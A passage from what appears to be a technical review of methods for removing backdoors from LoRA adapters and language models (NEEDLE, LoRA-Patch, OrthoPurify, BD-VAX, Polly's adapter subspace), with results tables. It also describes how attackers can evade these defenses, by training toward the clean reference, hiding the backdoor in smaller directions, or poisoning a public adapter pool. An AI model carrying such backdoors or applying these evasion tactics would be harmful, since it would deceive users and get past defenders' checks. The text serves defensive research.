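On Spark-X2.6-4B, the projection reduced the number of successful queries only from 42 to 39, and the training trigger still worked every time. Fu and Gao ruled out several explanations for the failure. Setting B to zero stopped the backdoor, so it wasn't in the base model. The measured differences were nearly as consistent as on Qwen2.5-0.5B, with average cosines of 0.87 and 0.93, so noise probably wasn't the cause. The choice of adapted matrices didn't seem responsible either, because the projection still worked on a Qwen adapter limited to the feed-forward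 matrices.

The remaining possibility was the redundancy described in the previous section. The scaling test supports it, because the training trigger stopped working only when the adapter was scaled by 0.3, which leaves 9% of its energy. If the energy were spread evenly over eight directions, projecting out one would leave 87.5% of it, so the projection would be unlikely to stop the trigger.

The scaling test shows that the backdoor is strong, but a strong backdoor could also lie in one or two directions that the suffixes did not reveal. Projecting out two, three or more directions on the same adapter would distinguish between these explanations. Scaling to 0.3 does work, with a modest rise in perplexity on benign answers, from 1.15 to 1.75 by Fu and Gao's measure.

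With polite suffixes, a defender doesn't need to know the trigger, but without knowing it, they can't check whether the edit worked. On Spark, where the suffixes failed, the procedure would still have run normally and produced an adapter that looked sanitized.

### NEEDLE: a known trigger and protected refusals

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, assume instead that the defender has already identified the trigger and where it goes in the prompt. Their method, NEEDLE, edits the model's full weight matrices rather than B and A. It needs neither the poisoned training data nor a clean copy of the model.

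NEEDLE looks for directions in the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. In the basic version, the defender takes 100 harmless prompts, adds the trigger to a copy of each, and has the model answer all 200. At each layer, the defender averages the residual stream over the answer tokens, separately for the triggered and untriggered prompts, and subtracts the untriggered mean from the triggered mean. The defender then removes the part of this difference that lies along the untriggered mean and scales the remainder to unit length to get the backdoor direction b.

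The choice of tokens affects how well the backdoor is removed. In a simplified version of the method, measuring at the last token of the prompt left ASR at 100% on Gemma-3-4B and 9% on Qwen3-4B. Averaging over the whole answer reduced these to 5.5% and 2.5%. Fu and Gao, by contrast, get their direction from prompts alone. They measure what the adapter adds in each matrix, where they have at most eight dimensions to choose from, while NEEDLE has to find one direction in the model's whole residual stream.

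NEEDLE's direction, b, seems to represent mainly the payload. One attack makes the model answer "You are stupid!", and when Kim and colleagues translated b for that attack into vocabulary words, the top results included "stupid" and "idiots". For an attack that inserts a fake API key into code, the top results included "KEY" and "PRIVATE".

For the insult backdoor on Gemma, deleting b alone reduced ASR from 100% to 5.5% but increased the share of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully by 14 percentage points. This appears to happen because b overlaps with the directions the model uses to refuse. The cosine similarity between b and the main refusal direction was only 0.11, but it was 0.40 between b and a four-dimensional refusal subspace.

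Kim and colleagues build this subspace by pairing 100 refusals of harmful requests with 100 harmful requests that the model answered. The mean difference in activations gives the main refusal direction, and an SVD of the remaining variation gives three more. Removing these three from Gemma's activations cut refusals from 95.3% to 26.6% on requests that the model had previously refused. Equally large changes in random directions left refusals at 64% or more.

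Let the columns of R be these four directions, and let u = (I − RRᵀ)b be the part of b outside the subspace. (This u is unrelated to Fu and Gao's.) For each matrix W that writes to the residual stream, NEEDLE computes

W′ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖².

Since bᵀu = ‖u‖², multiplying by bᵀ gives bᵀW′ = 0, so the matrix's output has no component along b. Since Rᵀu = 0, multiplying by Rᵀ gives RᵀW′ = RᵀW, so the output along the refusal directions stays the same. However, protecting these directions can require a larger edit, because the size of the edit grows as 1/‖u‖. The edit becomes large when b lies mostly inside the refusal subspace, and no edit can meet both conditions when b lies entirely inside it.

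An edit to one layer changes the inputs to later layers, which can disturb refusals even if each matrix satisfies the equations. NEEDLE therefore edits layers 12 to 34 in order. After each edit, it fits a small correction to the feed-forward output that restores the refusal part of the activations without adding anything along b. On the insult backdoor, protecting one refusal direction reduced the rise in harmful answers from 14.0 to 11.6 points. Protecting four reduced it to 7.1, and editing the layers in order brought it to 5.8.

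Kim and colleagues tested three backdoor behaviors (the insult, the fake API key and a refusal of harmless requests), each with two triggers. For comparison, they used four defenses that fine-tune the model. The first trains on clean examples, and the second trains on the same examples with the trigger inserted. The third, CROW, penalizes abrupt changes in activations between layers. The fourth, BD-VAX, from *Purifying Generative LLMs* (Li and Kim, 2026), needs no knowledge of the trigger. It adds artificial backdoors to several copies of the model, identifies weight changes that recur across them, suppresses the matching components and then fine-tunes.

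| Defense | Uses the trigger | Gemma-3-4B ASR | Qwen3-4B ASR | Gemma capability loss | Qwen capability loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% | – | – |
| Clean fine-tuning | No | 69.3% | 65.4% | −0.8% | −2.0% |
| Fine-tuning with trigger inserted | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% | −0.7% | −1.9% |
| CROW | No | 5.0% | 63.3% | 14.8% | 4.5% |
| BD-VAX | No | 37.6% | 27.8% | −1.6% | −3.9% |
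| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

The figures are averages over the six attacks, and a negative loss means that benchmark scores improved. Fine-tuning on triggered examples is the fairest comparison with NEEDLE, because both defenses use the same knowledge of the trigger. Fine-tuning almost eliminated the insult and refusal backdoors but left the API-key backdoor working on at least 84% of prompts. NEEDLE reduced that rate to 0% on both models.

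The backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests was the hardest for NEEDLE, with an ASR of up to 15.5% on Qwen. The formula predicts this, because b for this backdoor lies largely within the subspace the method protects. Kim and colleagues had to measure b differently for this attack, using the same ordinary answer after both the triggered and the untriggered prompt.

The share of harmful answers rose by an average of 4.0 points on Gemma and fell by an average of 3.7 on Qwen. The average drop on Qwen comes from one attack, where the share fell by 28.5 points. Across the other five attacks, it rose by an average of 1.2 points.

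NEEDLE also worked on models that Kim and colleagues had backdoored by full fine-tuning, reducing the attack success rate from 100% to 5% on Gemma and 2% on Qwen. A single direction per layer can therefore account for much of a backdoor's effect even when the weight changes aren't restricted to low rank.

NEEDLE has two main drawbacks for someone with a suspect adapter. It requires the trigger, and it removes what the trusted base weights write along b as well as what the adapter writes. Applying its formula to B alone would leave the base weights unchanged and keep the adapter as a separate file, but Kim and colleagues tested only the full-model version.

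### Steering the model at run time

LoRA-Patch, the method of Huo and colleagues, targets backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. It pushes the model toward refusal while the model generates text, without looking for a backdoor direction. It needs no trigger and changes no weights.

The defender runs harmful and harmless prompts through the base model and through the model with the adapter. In each of the last eight layers, the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts gives a refusal direction. Let b now be the base model's refusal direction at unit length, and let o be the part of the adapted model's refusal direction perpendicular to b, also at unit length. During generation, the method replaces each activation h in these layers by

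h + 1.1b + 0.6o.

Huo and colleagues chose this approach because backdoored adapters changed the refusal direction more than a clean adapter did. They tested it on rank-32 adapters trained on GSM8K math problems or on CommonsenseQA, with five kinds of trigger. Each figure in the table is an average over the five kinds.

| Model | Task | ASR before | ASR after | Task accuracy before | Task accuracy after |
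|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | GSM8K | 76.8% | 39.0% | 72.3% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 73.7% | 40.2% | 70.6% | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 78.2% | 50.1% | 59.7% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | CommonsenseQA | 73.5% | 42.0% | 82.4% | 82.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CommonsenseQA | 75.4% | 60.4% | 79.7% | 80.2% |
| Mistral-7B | CommonsenseQA | 78.6% | 71.1% | 80.2% | 79.9% |

The backdoor still worked on well over a third of prompts in every row, and on Mistral with CommonsenseQA the method made little difference. But the alternatives did worse. On Llama-3-8B with GSM8K, ASR was 78.4% after clean fine-tuning, 80.2% after pruning and 74.6% after CROW. The fine-tuning used 300 math problems, which contained nothing to retrain the model to refuse. The pruning removed 30% of the weights from the full model's linear layers, so its result is weak evidence about pruning an adapter's rank components.

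The results depended heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. The main results use math problems as the harmless prompts, so the measured direction probably reflects the difference between math and other text as well as between harmless and harmful text. When Huo and colleagues used general instructions from Alpaca instead, the average ASR on Llama-3-8B fell to 22.8%, and math accuracy was 71.0%, slightly higher than with the math prompts. This suggests that the main table understates what the method can do.

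The choice of layers matters even more. On Llama-3-8B with one of the triggers, steering the last four layers left ASR at 63.6%, and steering the last eight reduced it to 22.2%. Steering any earlier block of eight layers reduced math accuracy to 2% or less. Steering the first eight layers resulted in 100% ASR and no correct math answers, so the scoring may have counted broken text as a successful attack.

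LoRA-Patch makes the model more likely to refuse whether or not a trigger is present. Math accuracy would not show whether the patched model also refuses more requests that are borderline but legitimate. There is also little reason to expect more refusal to stop a backdoor like Fu and Gao's, which adds a malicious command to the answer to an ordinary technical question.

### Fu and Gao's versions of NEEDLE and LoRA-Patch

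Fu and Gao also report results for NEEDLE and LoRA-Patch on their main Qwen2.5-0.5B adapter, but they rewrote both methods as edits to B, so the results don't measure the original methods. ASR on the 240 queries was 27.5% after the rewritten NEEDLE and 0% after the rewritten LoRA-Patch.

Fu and Gao's version of NEEDLE protects the main direction of the adapter's output on clean prompts instead of a refusal subspace. It also uses a different formula, which projects B away from the part of the trigger-difference direction that is perpendicular to the clean direction. If c is the cosine between the trigger and clean directions, this leaves a share c² of the energy along the trigger direction. The share averaged 55%, which they give as the reason the method failed.

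The 55% remainder comes from Fu and Gao's re-implementation; NEEDLE's original formula doesn't leave it. If b = (0.6, 0.8), the protected direction is (1, 0) and the backdoor output is 5b = (3, 4), Fu and Gao's projection deletes the second coordinate and leaves (3, 0), which still has a component of 1.8 along b. NEEDLE's formula gives (3, −2.25), which keeps the protected coordinate at 3 and has no component along b, because 0.6 × 3 = 0.8 × 2.25. The output is still large, so NEEDLE's formula doesn't guarantee that the backdoor stops working.

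Their version of LoRA-Patch computes

B′ = (I − uuᵀ)B + λccᵀB,

where u is again the trigger-difference direction, c is now the clean direction itself and λ sets the strength. The first term is Fu and Gao's own projection, which had already brought ASR to 0% on this adapter. The original adds refusal vectors to activations and leaves B alone, so its 39.0% on Llama-3-8B and the 0% here come from two different defenses, tested against different kinds of backdoor.

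## Can a clean reference show which directions are malicious?

Polite suffixes mostly elicit an adapter's strongest output, and they can't be used to distinguish a backdoor from a skill. A defender can instead compare the suspect update with a clean reference update trained on trusted data. Directions that appear in both updates probably serve the task, while those that appear only in the suspect update might serve a backdoor or hold part of the skill that the reference never learned.

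Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, used this comparison to build OrthoPurify, a defense for models that answer questions about images. In these models, an image encoder turns a picture into vectors, and a small module translates the vectors into inputs for the language model. Yang and colleagues call this module an adapter, but in their main experiments it consists of full-size matrices rather than a LoRA, and ΔW is the difference between the suspect weights and the publicly released ones.

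### From two updates to one edit

OrthoPurify treats each weight matrix separately:

1. Compute the SVD of the suspect update ΔW and put its top ten input directions in the columns of a matrix V_s.
2. Starting from the released weights, train for 2 to 16 steps on a few clean examples. The main experiments use eight steps and 64 examples.
3. Put the top ten input directions of this short update in the columns of V_c.
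4. Compute the principal angles between the two ten-dimensional subspaces.
5. Treat every suspect direction with an angle above 50 degrees as hijacked by the backdoor. Collect these directions in the columns of D and replace ΔW with ΔW(I − DDᵀ).

The last step is an input-side projection. The whole procedure took 46 seconds on one GPU.

Principal angles extend the idea of an angle between two lines to larger subspaces. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on. One SVD gives all of them:

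V_sᵀV_c = P diag(cos θ₁, …, cos θₖ) Qᵀ.

The columns of V_sP are the matching directions in the suspect subspace.

Suppose the suspect update's top two input directions are (1,1,0)/√2 and (1,−1,0)/√2, which span a horizontal plane. The clean update's are (1,0,0) and (0,0.26,0.97), which span a plane tilted 75 degrees from horizontal. The two planes share the line through (1,0,0), so the first principal angle is 0. The second is 75 degrees and belongs to the suspect direction (0,1,0). OrthoPurify would keep the update's response to (1,0,0) and delete its response to (0,1,0). Checking the suspect's singular directions one at a time would miss (0,1,0), because each one mixes it with (1,0,0) and lies only 43 degrees from the clean plane.

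### Results on six attacks

Yang and colleagues trained backdoors into LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B that made the models output the phrase "you have been hacked lol". The triggers were visual, including a patch of noise, a faint Hello Kitty image over the whole picture, a slight warp and an invisible watermark. The phrase replaced the answer in four of the six attacks and appeared inside an otherwise normal answer in the other two (TrojVLM and VLOOD). Poisoned examples made up 10% to 30% of the training data.

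The tests covered two models, two tasks (captioning and question answering) and six attacks, for a total of 24 combinations. The defense reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from between 82% and 100% to 0% in all 24. With 512 test images per combination, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. Scores on clean images rose in 15 of the 24 cases. The largest drop was from 70.2 to 61.4, on question answering with LLaVA after the defense removed the VLOOD backdoor. Four other defenses were much less reliable. For example, fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples left ASR above 83% for five of the six attacks on LLaVA captioning.

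Yang and colleagues compared the top five directions of a backdoored LLaVA update with those of a fully trained clean one. For every attack, most angles were below 30 degrees and one was above 70, even though the singular values barely differed.

Yang and colleagues ran a control experiment on LLaVA captioning to test whether the hijacked directions in particular matter. For each attack, they compared removing the hijacked directions with removing the same number chosen at random from the suspect's top directions, and with removing the same number chosen for their close alignment with the reference. They averaged the random results over five draws.

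| Attack | ASR, no defense | ASR, hijacked removed | ASR, random removed | ASR, most aligned removed | Energy removed, hijacked | Energy removed, most aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 99.4% | 0% | 70.7% | 83.8% | 3.4% | 15.4% |
| Blended | 97.9% | 0% | 58.5% | 72.1% | 5.8% | 26.3% |
| WaNet | 98.6% | 0% | 60.2% | 0% | 4.5% | 19.4% |
| ISSBA | 98.4% | 0% | 36.9% | 0% | 3.0% | 10.0% |
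| TrojVLM | 100% | 0% | 60.0% | 93.4% | 12.9% | 17.3% |
| VLOOD | 81.6% | 0% | 42.7% | 4.5% | 14.9% | 21.1% |

This is better evidence that the edit targeted the right directions than the pruning results on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where removing random components worked nearly as well as removing chosen ones. Here the random draws gave results from 0% to 100%, and removing more energy from the aligned directions often failed. The edits were also small, since the hijacked directions held 3% to 15% of the update's energy, far less than the single largest direction in Fu and Gao's Qwen adapter.

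However, the hijacked directions do not contain the whole backdoor. When Yang and colleagues kept only those directions and deleted the rest of the update, ASR was low. The backdoor depends on the hijacked directions but also on directions it shares with the task, and the projection leaves the shared ones in place.

The released LLaVA module can already pass images to the language model, but Yang and colleagues don't report its caption score without any update. It's therefore hard to say how much of the clean performance after the edit comes from the part of the update that remains.

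### Why a few training steps can be enough

Yang and colleagues can stop training the reference early because only its directions matter, not its size. After T steps of gradient descent, the update is the average gradient multiplied by a number, and this scaling doesn't change the singular directions.

The average gradient equals the true mean gradient μ plus noise E, and the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. A theorem by Wedin then limits how far the top k directions can be from those of μ:

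sin(angle) ≤ ‖E‖ / (σₖ(μ) − σₖ₊₁(μ)),

where the denominator is the gap between the last singular value kept and the first one dropped. If the gap is 4 and the noise after two steps has size 2, the angle is at most 30 degrees. After eight steps the noise is half as large, and the limit falls to about 14 degrees.

The derivation assumes that every gradient comes from the same distribution, which is reasonable only while the weights are close to their starting values. An adapter trained for thousands of steps may move into legitimate directions that the first eight steps don't reveal. For these attacks, though, the approximation was good. After two steps, the hijacked directions found with the short reference had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those found using a fully trained reference. Eight clean examples were enough to reduce the attack success rate to 0%. The number of directions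 compared mattered more, since using only the top three left several attacks working.

### Large angles in clean models

Yang and colleagues also ran OrthoPurify on four models that they had trained without poison, and it flagged and removed directions in all of them. An angle above 50 degrees therefore shows only that the short reference run didn't produce a direction, not that the direction is malicious. The edits raised the scores of three models, but the fourth, LLaVA on question answering, fell from 71.0 to 66.9.

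The projection removes more of the skill when the reference is poorly matched. Yang and colleagues repeated the BadNet captioning test with references trained on other data. ASR was 0% every time, but the caption score after the edit fell from 125.9 with matched data to 111.8 with photographs from a different collection and 112.0 with much shorter captions. The backdoored model had scored 121.5 before the edit. A reference that captures less of the task has less in common with the skill, so the projection deletes more of the skill along with the backdoor.

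Someone might download an adapter for an unusual task, mainly to get a house style or a specialized format. If the defender's 64 examples don't show either, the adapter's most useful directions could have the largest angles.

### When the attacker trains toward the reference

The opposite error is to keep a malicious direction because it resembles the reference. An attacker can aim for this by adding a penalty to the training loss,

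λ‖ΔW(I − V_cV_cᵀ)‖_F²,

which discourages any part of the update outside the clean subspace. Yang and colleagues tried it with the BadNet attack on LLaVA captioning. The table gives ASR without a defense and with three thresholds for the angle.

| Penalty λ | No defense | 50° | 30° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 97.7% | 95.3% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 99.2% | 95.3% | 25.0% | 0% |
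| 0.27 | 93.8% | 91.4% | 10.9% | 0% |
| 0.28 | 5.5% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |

An attacker who trains with a mild penalty (λ) defeats the default threshold of 50 degrees. Lowering the threshold to 20 degrees restores the defense, and a penalty above 0.27 breaks the backdoor during the attacker's training. Yang and colleagues advise a defender who suspects such an attack to lower the threshold as far as clean performance allows. A threshold of 20 degrees reduces performance because it lies inside the range where they had found shared task directions. At λ = 0.26, it lowered the caption score from 125.4 to 116.9.

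They also tried penalizing the update's ten largest singular values, to push the backdoor into smaller directions that OrthoPurify doesn't inspect. The largest singular value fell by 63% and the backdoor still worked when no defense was applied, but OrthoPurify reduced ASR to between 0% and 7.6%. It did so by flagging 16 or 17 directions in most of these runs, compared with 7 without the penalty.

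### Does the method work on LoRA?

Yang and colleagues report one experiment with a LoRA on LLaVA-7B. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 0% for BadNet and to 1.56% (eight of 512 images) for TrojVLM. Caption scores fell by less than a point. They don't give the LoRA's rank or say which matrices it modified, and they used image triggers, so the experiment is limited evidence about text backdoors in language-model adapters.

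The short training run also needs care when the reference is itself a LoRA. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to ΔW, the gradients for the two factors are

∇B = βGAᵀ and ∇A = βBᵀG.

B starts at zero, so the gradient for A is zero and the first step changes only B. After a few steps, A is still close to its random starting values. The input directions of BA come from A, so the reference's input directions would be mostly random. For two random eight-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, every principal angle is typically about 85 degrees or more, so nearly the whole suspect adapter would look hijacked when compared with this reference.

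A defender can avoid this by training the full matrix W for the reference, which is feasible for a few steps on a small model, or by comparing output directions instead. The first step sets B to a multiple of GAᵀ, whose columns are combinations of G's columns, so even a brief LoRA run learns output directions that reflect the clean data. The rank also limits k, which can't usefully exceed eight for a rank-8 update because there are only eight directions to compare.

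### Projecting both sides

OrthoPurify deletes input directions, while trigger-difference projection deletes output directions. Dual-end null-space projection does both:

ΔW′ = (I − UUᵀ)ΔW(I − VVᵀ),

where the columns of U are the unwanted output directions and those of V the unwanted input directions. On a LoRA it changes B to (I − UUᵀ)B and A to A(I − VVᵀ). Fu and Gao attribute the method to another 2026 paper by Li and Kim, *Backdoor Purification for LoRA-tuned LLMs via Null-Space Projection*.

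Adding the second, input-side projection helps when the defender's estimates of the directions are imperfect. The backdoor can be written as σpqᵀ, where q is the trigger's input direction and p is the payload's output direction. If the estimate of p is off by an angle φ and the estimate of q by an angle ψ, the output-side projection alone reduces the backdoor's strength from σ to σ sin φ, and both projections together reduce it to σ sin φ sin ψ. With errors of 30 degrees, 50% of the original strength remains after the output-side projection and 25% after both. However, using both projections also weakens any skill that shares either direction.

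Fu and Gao reproduced the method on their Qwen2.5-0.5B adapter with one direction on each side, chosen in two ways. The first version uses the top singular directions of ΔW for U and V. The second projection then does nothing, because (I − u₁u₁ᵀ)ΔW has already deleted the term σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, and no other term responds to v₁. This version is therefore identical to removing the top direction. The second version uses directions measured from the difference that a trigger makes. These generally aren't a matching pair of singular directions, so each projection has an effect. Both versions brought ASR to 0% before any further training. In Fu and Gao's own two-sided edit, adding the second side raised perplexity on benign answers only slightly, from 23.33 with the output side alone to 23.56.

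This leaves open how to choose U and V. A defender could derive them by comparing the untrusted update's input subspace with that of a clean reference, and then comparing their output subspaces, but neither paper tests that combination.

Fu and Gao use a clean reference to refill the adapter instead. They delete six directions on each side of a rank-8 adapter, then put the reference's leading singular directions in their place. With the refilled adapter, the model had an attack success rate of 0% on 1,000 queries and a perplexity of 6.54, far better than the 24.59 it had with no adapter. But little of the original adapter remains. The finished update has a norm of 9.89, and the part from the suspect adapter has a norm of 1.28. The two parts write to perpendicular output directions, so their squared norms add, and the defender's reference supplies about 98% of the total. A reference trained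 on only 100 examples still supplies about 91%.

### Learning from artificial backdoors

A defender without a clean reference can create backdoors and study them. BD-VAX, from Li and Kim's earlier paper, trains pairs of models from the suspect one. Both models in a pair train on the same clean data, but one also learns an invented backdoor, such as answering "You are garbage!" to prompts containing "PurpleWolf". Subtracting one model from the other removes most of the effect of the clean data. Li and Kim repeat this with different triggers and insults, identify the attention heads and feed-forward channels that change most consistently, and remove or reset them before fine-tuning.

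Both members of each pair contain the original backdoor, so the subtraction cancels it too. The remaining difference shows where the model stores new backdoors. The method depends on the attacker's backdoor using the same components, which may be why about a third of attacks still worked in Kim and colleagues' comparison.

Li and Kim also found that backdoors can be highly redundant. In a poisoned Llama-2-7B-Chat, deleting the update to all the feed-forward layers stopped the backdoor, but deleting it from fewer than 12 consecutive blocks did not. The backdoor also survived when they shuffled the updates among layers. A reference-based projection could therefore fail by missing the backdoor in only a few layers.

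*Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents ProtoPurify, which aims to make this kind of preparation reusable. ProtoPurify builds a pool of backdoor vectors by contrasting clean models with backdoored ones, then uses the pool to edit suspect models. The editing doesn't require known triggers or clean data from the user's task. The pool is a reference for malicious directions, and it seems likely to work best on backdoors that resemble the ones in it.

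### A subspace built from 196 adapters

A single reference covers one task, but public hubs hold adapters for many. Polly (2026), in *Learning Only What Valid Adapters Can Express*, used 196 public LoRAs for flan-t5-large to estimate a subspace of normal updates and then confined new training to it. In outline, if m is the pool's average update and D₁, …, D₁₂₈ are directions along which its members vary, every reachable update has the form

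ΔW = m + c₁D₁ + … + c₁₂₈D₁₂₈,

and training adjusts only the 128 numbers c₁ to c₁₂₈.

On clean classification data, this matched ordinary LoRA training. When Polly inverted the training labels, ordinary LoRA's accuracy dropped to 3–26%, while the constrained model's stayed at 62–96% on tasks the pool covered. The constrained model couldn't fit the corrupted data, and its training loss on garbage was about 120 times that on clean data, which gives the operator a warning. On tasks the pool covered poorly, ordinary LoRA did better.

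Polly then let an attacker optimize a backdoor within the subspace. The backdoor succeeded 8% of the time on a task where its target behavior was unlike anything in the pool, compared with 100% for ordinary LoRA. It succeeded 85% of the time on another task, where many pool adapters already showed the target behavior. Polly acknowledges that two tasks can't establish a rule, but the pattern is what one would expect. The subspace blocks unusual outputs, but a backdoor can also do harm with an ordinary output given at the wrong moment, such as when a classifier labels an attack "benign".

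The method controls training, so it doesn't directly help someone with a finished adapter. The natural way to adapt it is to replace the adapter's update with the nearest point in the subspace. One encouraging finding from Polly is that 30% to 38% of an adapter's weight norm was redundant on the tasks tested. But the nearest point in weight space needn't be the one that best preserves the skill, because constrained training searches for a good solution inside the subspace, while projection keeps only the part of the finished solution that already lies there. The defender also loses the warning from the training loss. The closest substitute would be the share of the update that falls outside the subspace, but a new skill would raise that share too. A sum of many adapters also usually has a higher rank than any one of them, so the defender would have to truncate the result or merge it into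 the base model.

The protection also assumes that the pool is trustworthy, but its 196 files come from a public hub, and some of them could contain the same backdoor. If the defender keeps the directions along which the pool varies most, one poisoned adapter may add too little variance for its direction to be kept. When a fraction f of the pool carries a backdoor, the variance along the backdoor's direction is proportional to f(1 − f), so ten poisoned adapters out of 196 produce about 9.5 times as much variance as one. Tripling the backdoor's size in a single adapter produces nine times as much. An attacker who uploads several adapters, or one with an exaggerated backdoor, could therefore get the backdoor's direction into the subspace, and every later adapter with the same backdoor would then pass as normal.

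OrthoPurify's reference is easier to protect because a defender can read 64 training examples in an afternoon, while nobody can inspect 196 sets of weights by reading them.

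## How much legitimate skill does sanitizing cost?

A rank-8 adapter can write to only eight independent output directions in each matrix, and both its skill and any backdoor have to use them. If the skill needs seven directions and the backdoor needs two, they share at least one. Projecting out one direction removes an eighth of the skill's energy if the skill is spread evenly over all eight, but nearly all of it if the skill is concentrated in that direction. The input side has the same limit, because the adapter's A matrix reduces every input to eight numbers. A higher rank provides more directions, but nothing in ordinary training makes the skill and the backdoor use different ones.

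### The overlap index

Fu and Gao measured the overlap in their main Qwen2.5-0.5B adapter. In each matrix, let b be the trigger-difference direction and c the main direction of the adapter's output on ordinary prompts, both of unit length. Their overlap index is the squared cosine

S = (bᵀc)²,

which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. Its mean over 165 matrices was 0.547, which corresponds to an angle of about 42 degrees. (They left out three matrices in the first layer, where adding a suffix doesn't change the inputs they measure.) The median was 0.605. Two random directions in an eight-dimensional space would average 0.125.

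Projecting out b reduces the squared length of c from 1 to 1 − S, so on average only about 45% of the energy along the main clean direction remains.

The overlap also limits methods that protect c. Fu and Gao's rewritten version of NEEDLE leaves a share S of the energy along b, and the backdoor still worked on 33.5% of their 1,000 new queries. A method could instead remove everything along b while holding c fixed, as NEEDLE's original formula does for refusal directions. The edit would then be 1/√(1 − S) times as large as a plain projection, or about 1.5 times at the mean index and 3.2 times at an index of 0.9. The extra change affects the remaining directions, which may hold other parts of the skill.

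The index can be high even if the attacker didn't tie the backdoor to the skill, because B amplifies some directions more than others, which pulls both b and c toward its strongest output. If the inputs to B were spread evenly across all directions, b and c would coincide and the index would be 1 for any adapter, clean or poisoned. The index is also a poor predictor of the actual damage. Fu and Gao built another adapter to make its skill and backdoor compete, and its mean index was lower, at 0.469.

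### Multiple-choice questions

Fu and Gao used 300 multiple-choice questions, 100 each on arithmetic, logic and code, to test whether projection harms general ability. The sanitized model answered 38.3% correctly and the base model 38.7%. They differed on 39 questions, of which the base model got 20 right and the sanitized model 19. These results are compatible with a true loss of up to about four percentage points, so the test rules out severe damage but not a modest loss.

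Comparing the sanitized adapter with the base model reveals almost nothing about the adapter's own skill. Setting B to zero would give exactly the base model's 38.7%, so an edit that destroyed the adapter completely would pass. The relevant comparison is with the unsanitized adapter, which scored 41.3%. Sanitizing lowered that score by three points, and the whole drop came from logic, where the score fell from 41% to 32%. But the unsanitized adapter led the base model by only eight questions, which could easily be chance (p = 0.35). The adapter was trained on technical instructions, so there was little reason to expect a gain on these questions.

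### A skill that competes with the backdoor

The adapter with competing behaviors gives a better test because the base model lacks its skill entirely. Fu and Gao trained it to begin each answer with the header "Technical Solution", but the trigger makes it print "Malicious Shell" instead. They counted how many answers to 50 new instructions had the required header.

| Edit | Correct header | Perplexity | ASR on 240 queries |
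|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.17 | 25.0% |
| Trigger-difference projection | 86% | 12.88 | 0% |
| Four least active components removed | 94% | 12.08 | 0% |
| Two most trigger-sensitive components removed | 98% | 10.47 | 4.6% |
| B set to zero | 0% | 24.59 | 0% |

Projection broke the header in seven of the 50 answers. Fu and Gao attribute this to the header and the malicious text competing for the same output, since a single direction accounted for 86% of the variation that the suffixes produced. Pruning the four least active components also stopped the backdoor and broke only three headers. With 50 prompts, the difference between seven and three broken headers could be chance (p = 0.32). The comparison also favors pruning because Fu and Gao used the attack results to choose how many components to remove.

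Projecting an ordinary poisoned adapter raised the share of answers with a required three-part structure from 50% to 91.7%. The base model scored 83.3% without any adapter, so most of the improvement came from undoing the harm the poisoned adapter had done to the format. These percentages look like 6, 11 and 10 answers out of 12, so the projected adapter's lead over the base model is probably a single answer.

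Editing only some of the layers can also cause more clean prompts to trigger the malicious output. When Fu and Gao restricted the projection to the early or middle layers, the share of clean prompts that did so rose from 8.3% to 66.7%. They suggest that the edit disrupted the model's normal processing of instructions but left intact the later layers, which produce the payload.

### What projection does to a clean adapter

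Fu and Gao also projected an adapter with no backdoor, which they had trained to answer with short commands. Its replies averaged 56 characters, compared with 141 for the base model. They used polite suffixes, as a defender who knew nothing about the adapter would. The projection removed 23% of B's norm (41% of its energy), and the average reply grew to 119 characters.

The adapter had shortened replies by 85 characters, and sanitizing it lengthened them again by 63. It lost about three quarters of its effect on length, although B kept more than three quarters of its norm. The change in the weights is therefore a poor predictor of the loss of skill.

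In a clean adapter, the strong output that polite suffixes reveal is probably part of the skill, and may be why someone downloaded the adapter.

### Why perplexity misleads

Perplexity would have led a defender to the opposite conclusion about the clean adapter. If a reference answer has N tokens (words or pieces of words), the model's perplexity on it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to token i after seeing the tokens before it. Lower values mean that the model would have been more likely to write that particular answer.

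Projection erased most of the terse style that the clean adapter had correctly learned, yet the adapter's perplexity on long, generic reference answers improved from 75.5 to 40.7 (the base model's was 43.7). An adapter trained to stop after one command gives a low probability to the explanation that follows in a long reference answer, so perplexity falls as the adapter loses that style.

The choice of reference answers can change whether clean training appears to help or harm the model. Fu and Gao also report results on a set of answers where an adapter trained on 1,000 clean examples has a perplexity of 6.12, compared with 24.59 for the base model. This looks like a large improvement, even though clean training appears to do serious damage when measured on the wordy answers.

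The same caution applies to the three-trigger adapter, whose perplexity fell from 124.4 to 35.0 after projection with polite suffixes, compared with 43.7 for the base model. Some of that drop may reflect the removal of bad behavior and some the loss of a learned style, but we can't separate the two effects using perplexity alone.

After projection, the main poisoned adapter had a perplexity of 23.33, barely better than the 24.59 of a model with no adapter. Clean training reached 6.12 on the same answers. Measured by average log-probability, the projected adapter achieved about 4% of clean training's improvement. Either the projection removed nearly all of the adapter's skill or the adapter had little to begin with. The unsanitized adapter's perplexity on these answers would show which, but the comparison of defenses doesn't include it.

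### Screening before sanitizing

Projection deletes a direction from every adapter it receives, whether or not there is a backdoor to remove. Fu and Gao therefore advise against applying it to every upload and propose four stages:

1. Screen the adapter by testing its behavior and inspecting its internal signals.
2. If it looks suspicious, apply the projection, or the version that refills the adapter from a clean reference.
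3. Filter the model's output while it runs.
4. Periodically check whether brief training brings the backdoor back.

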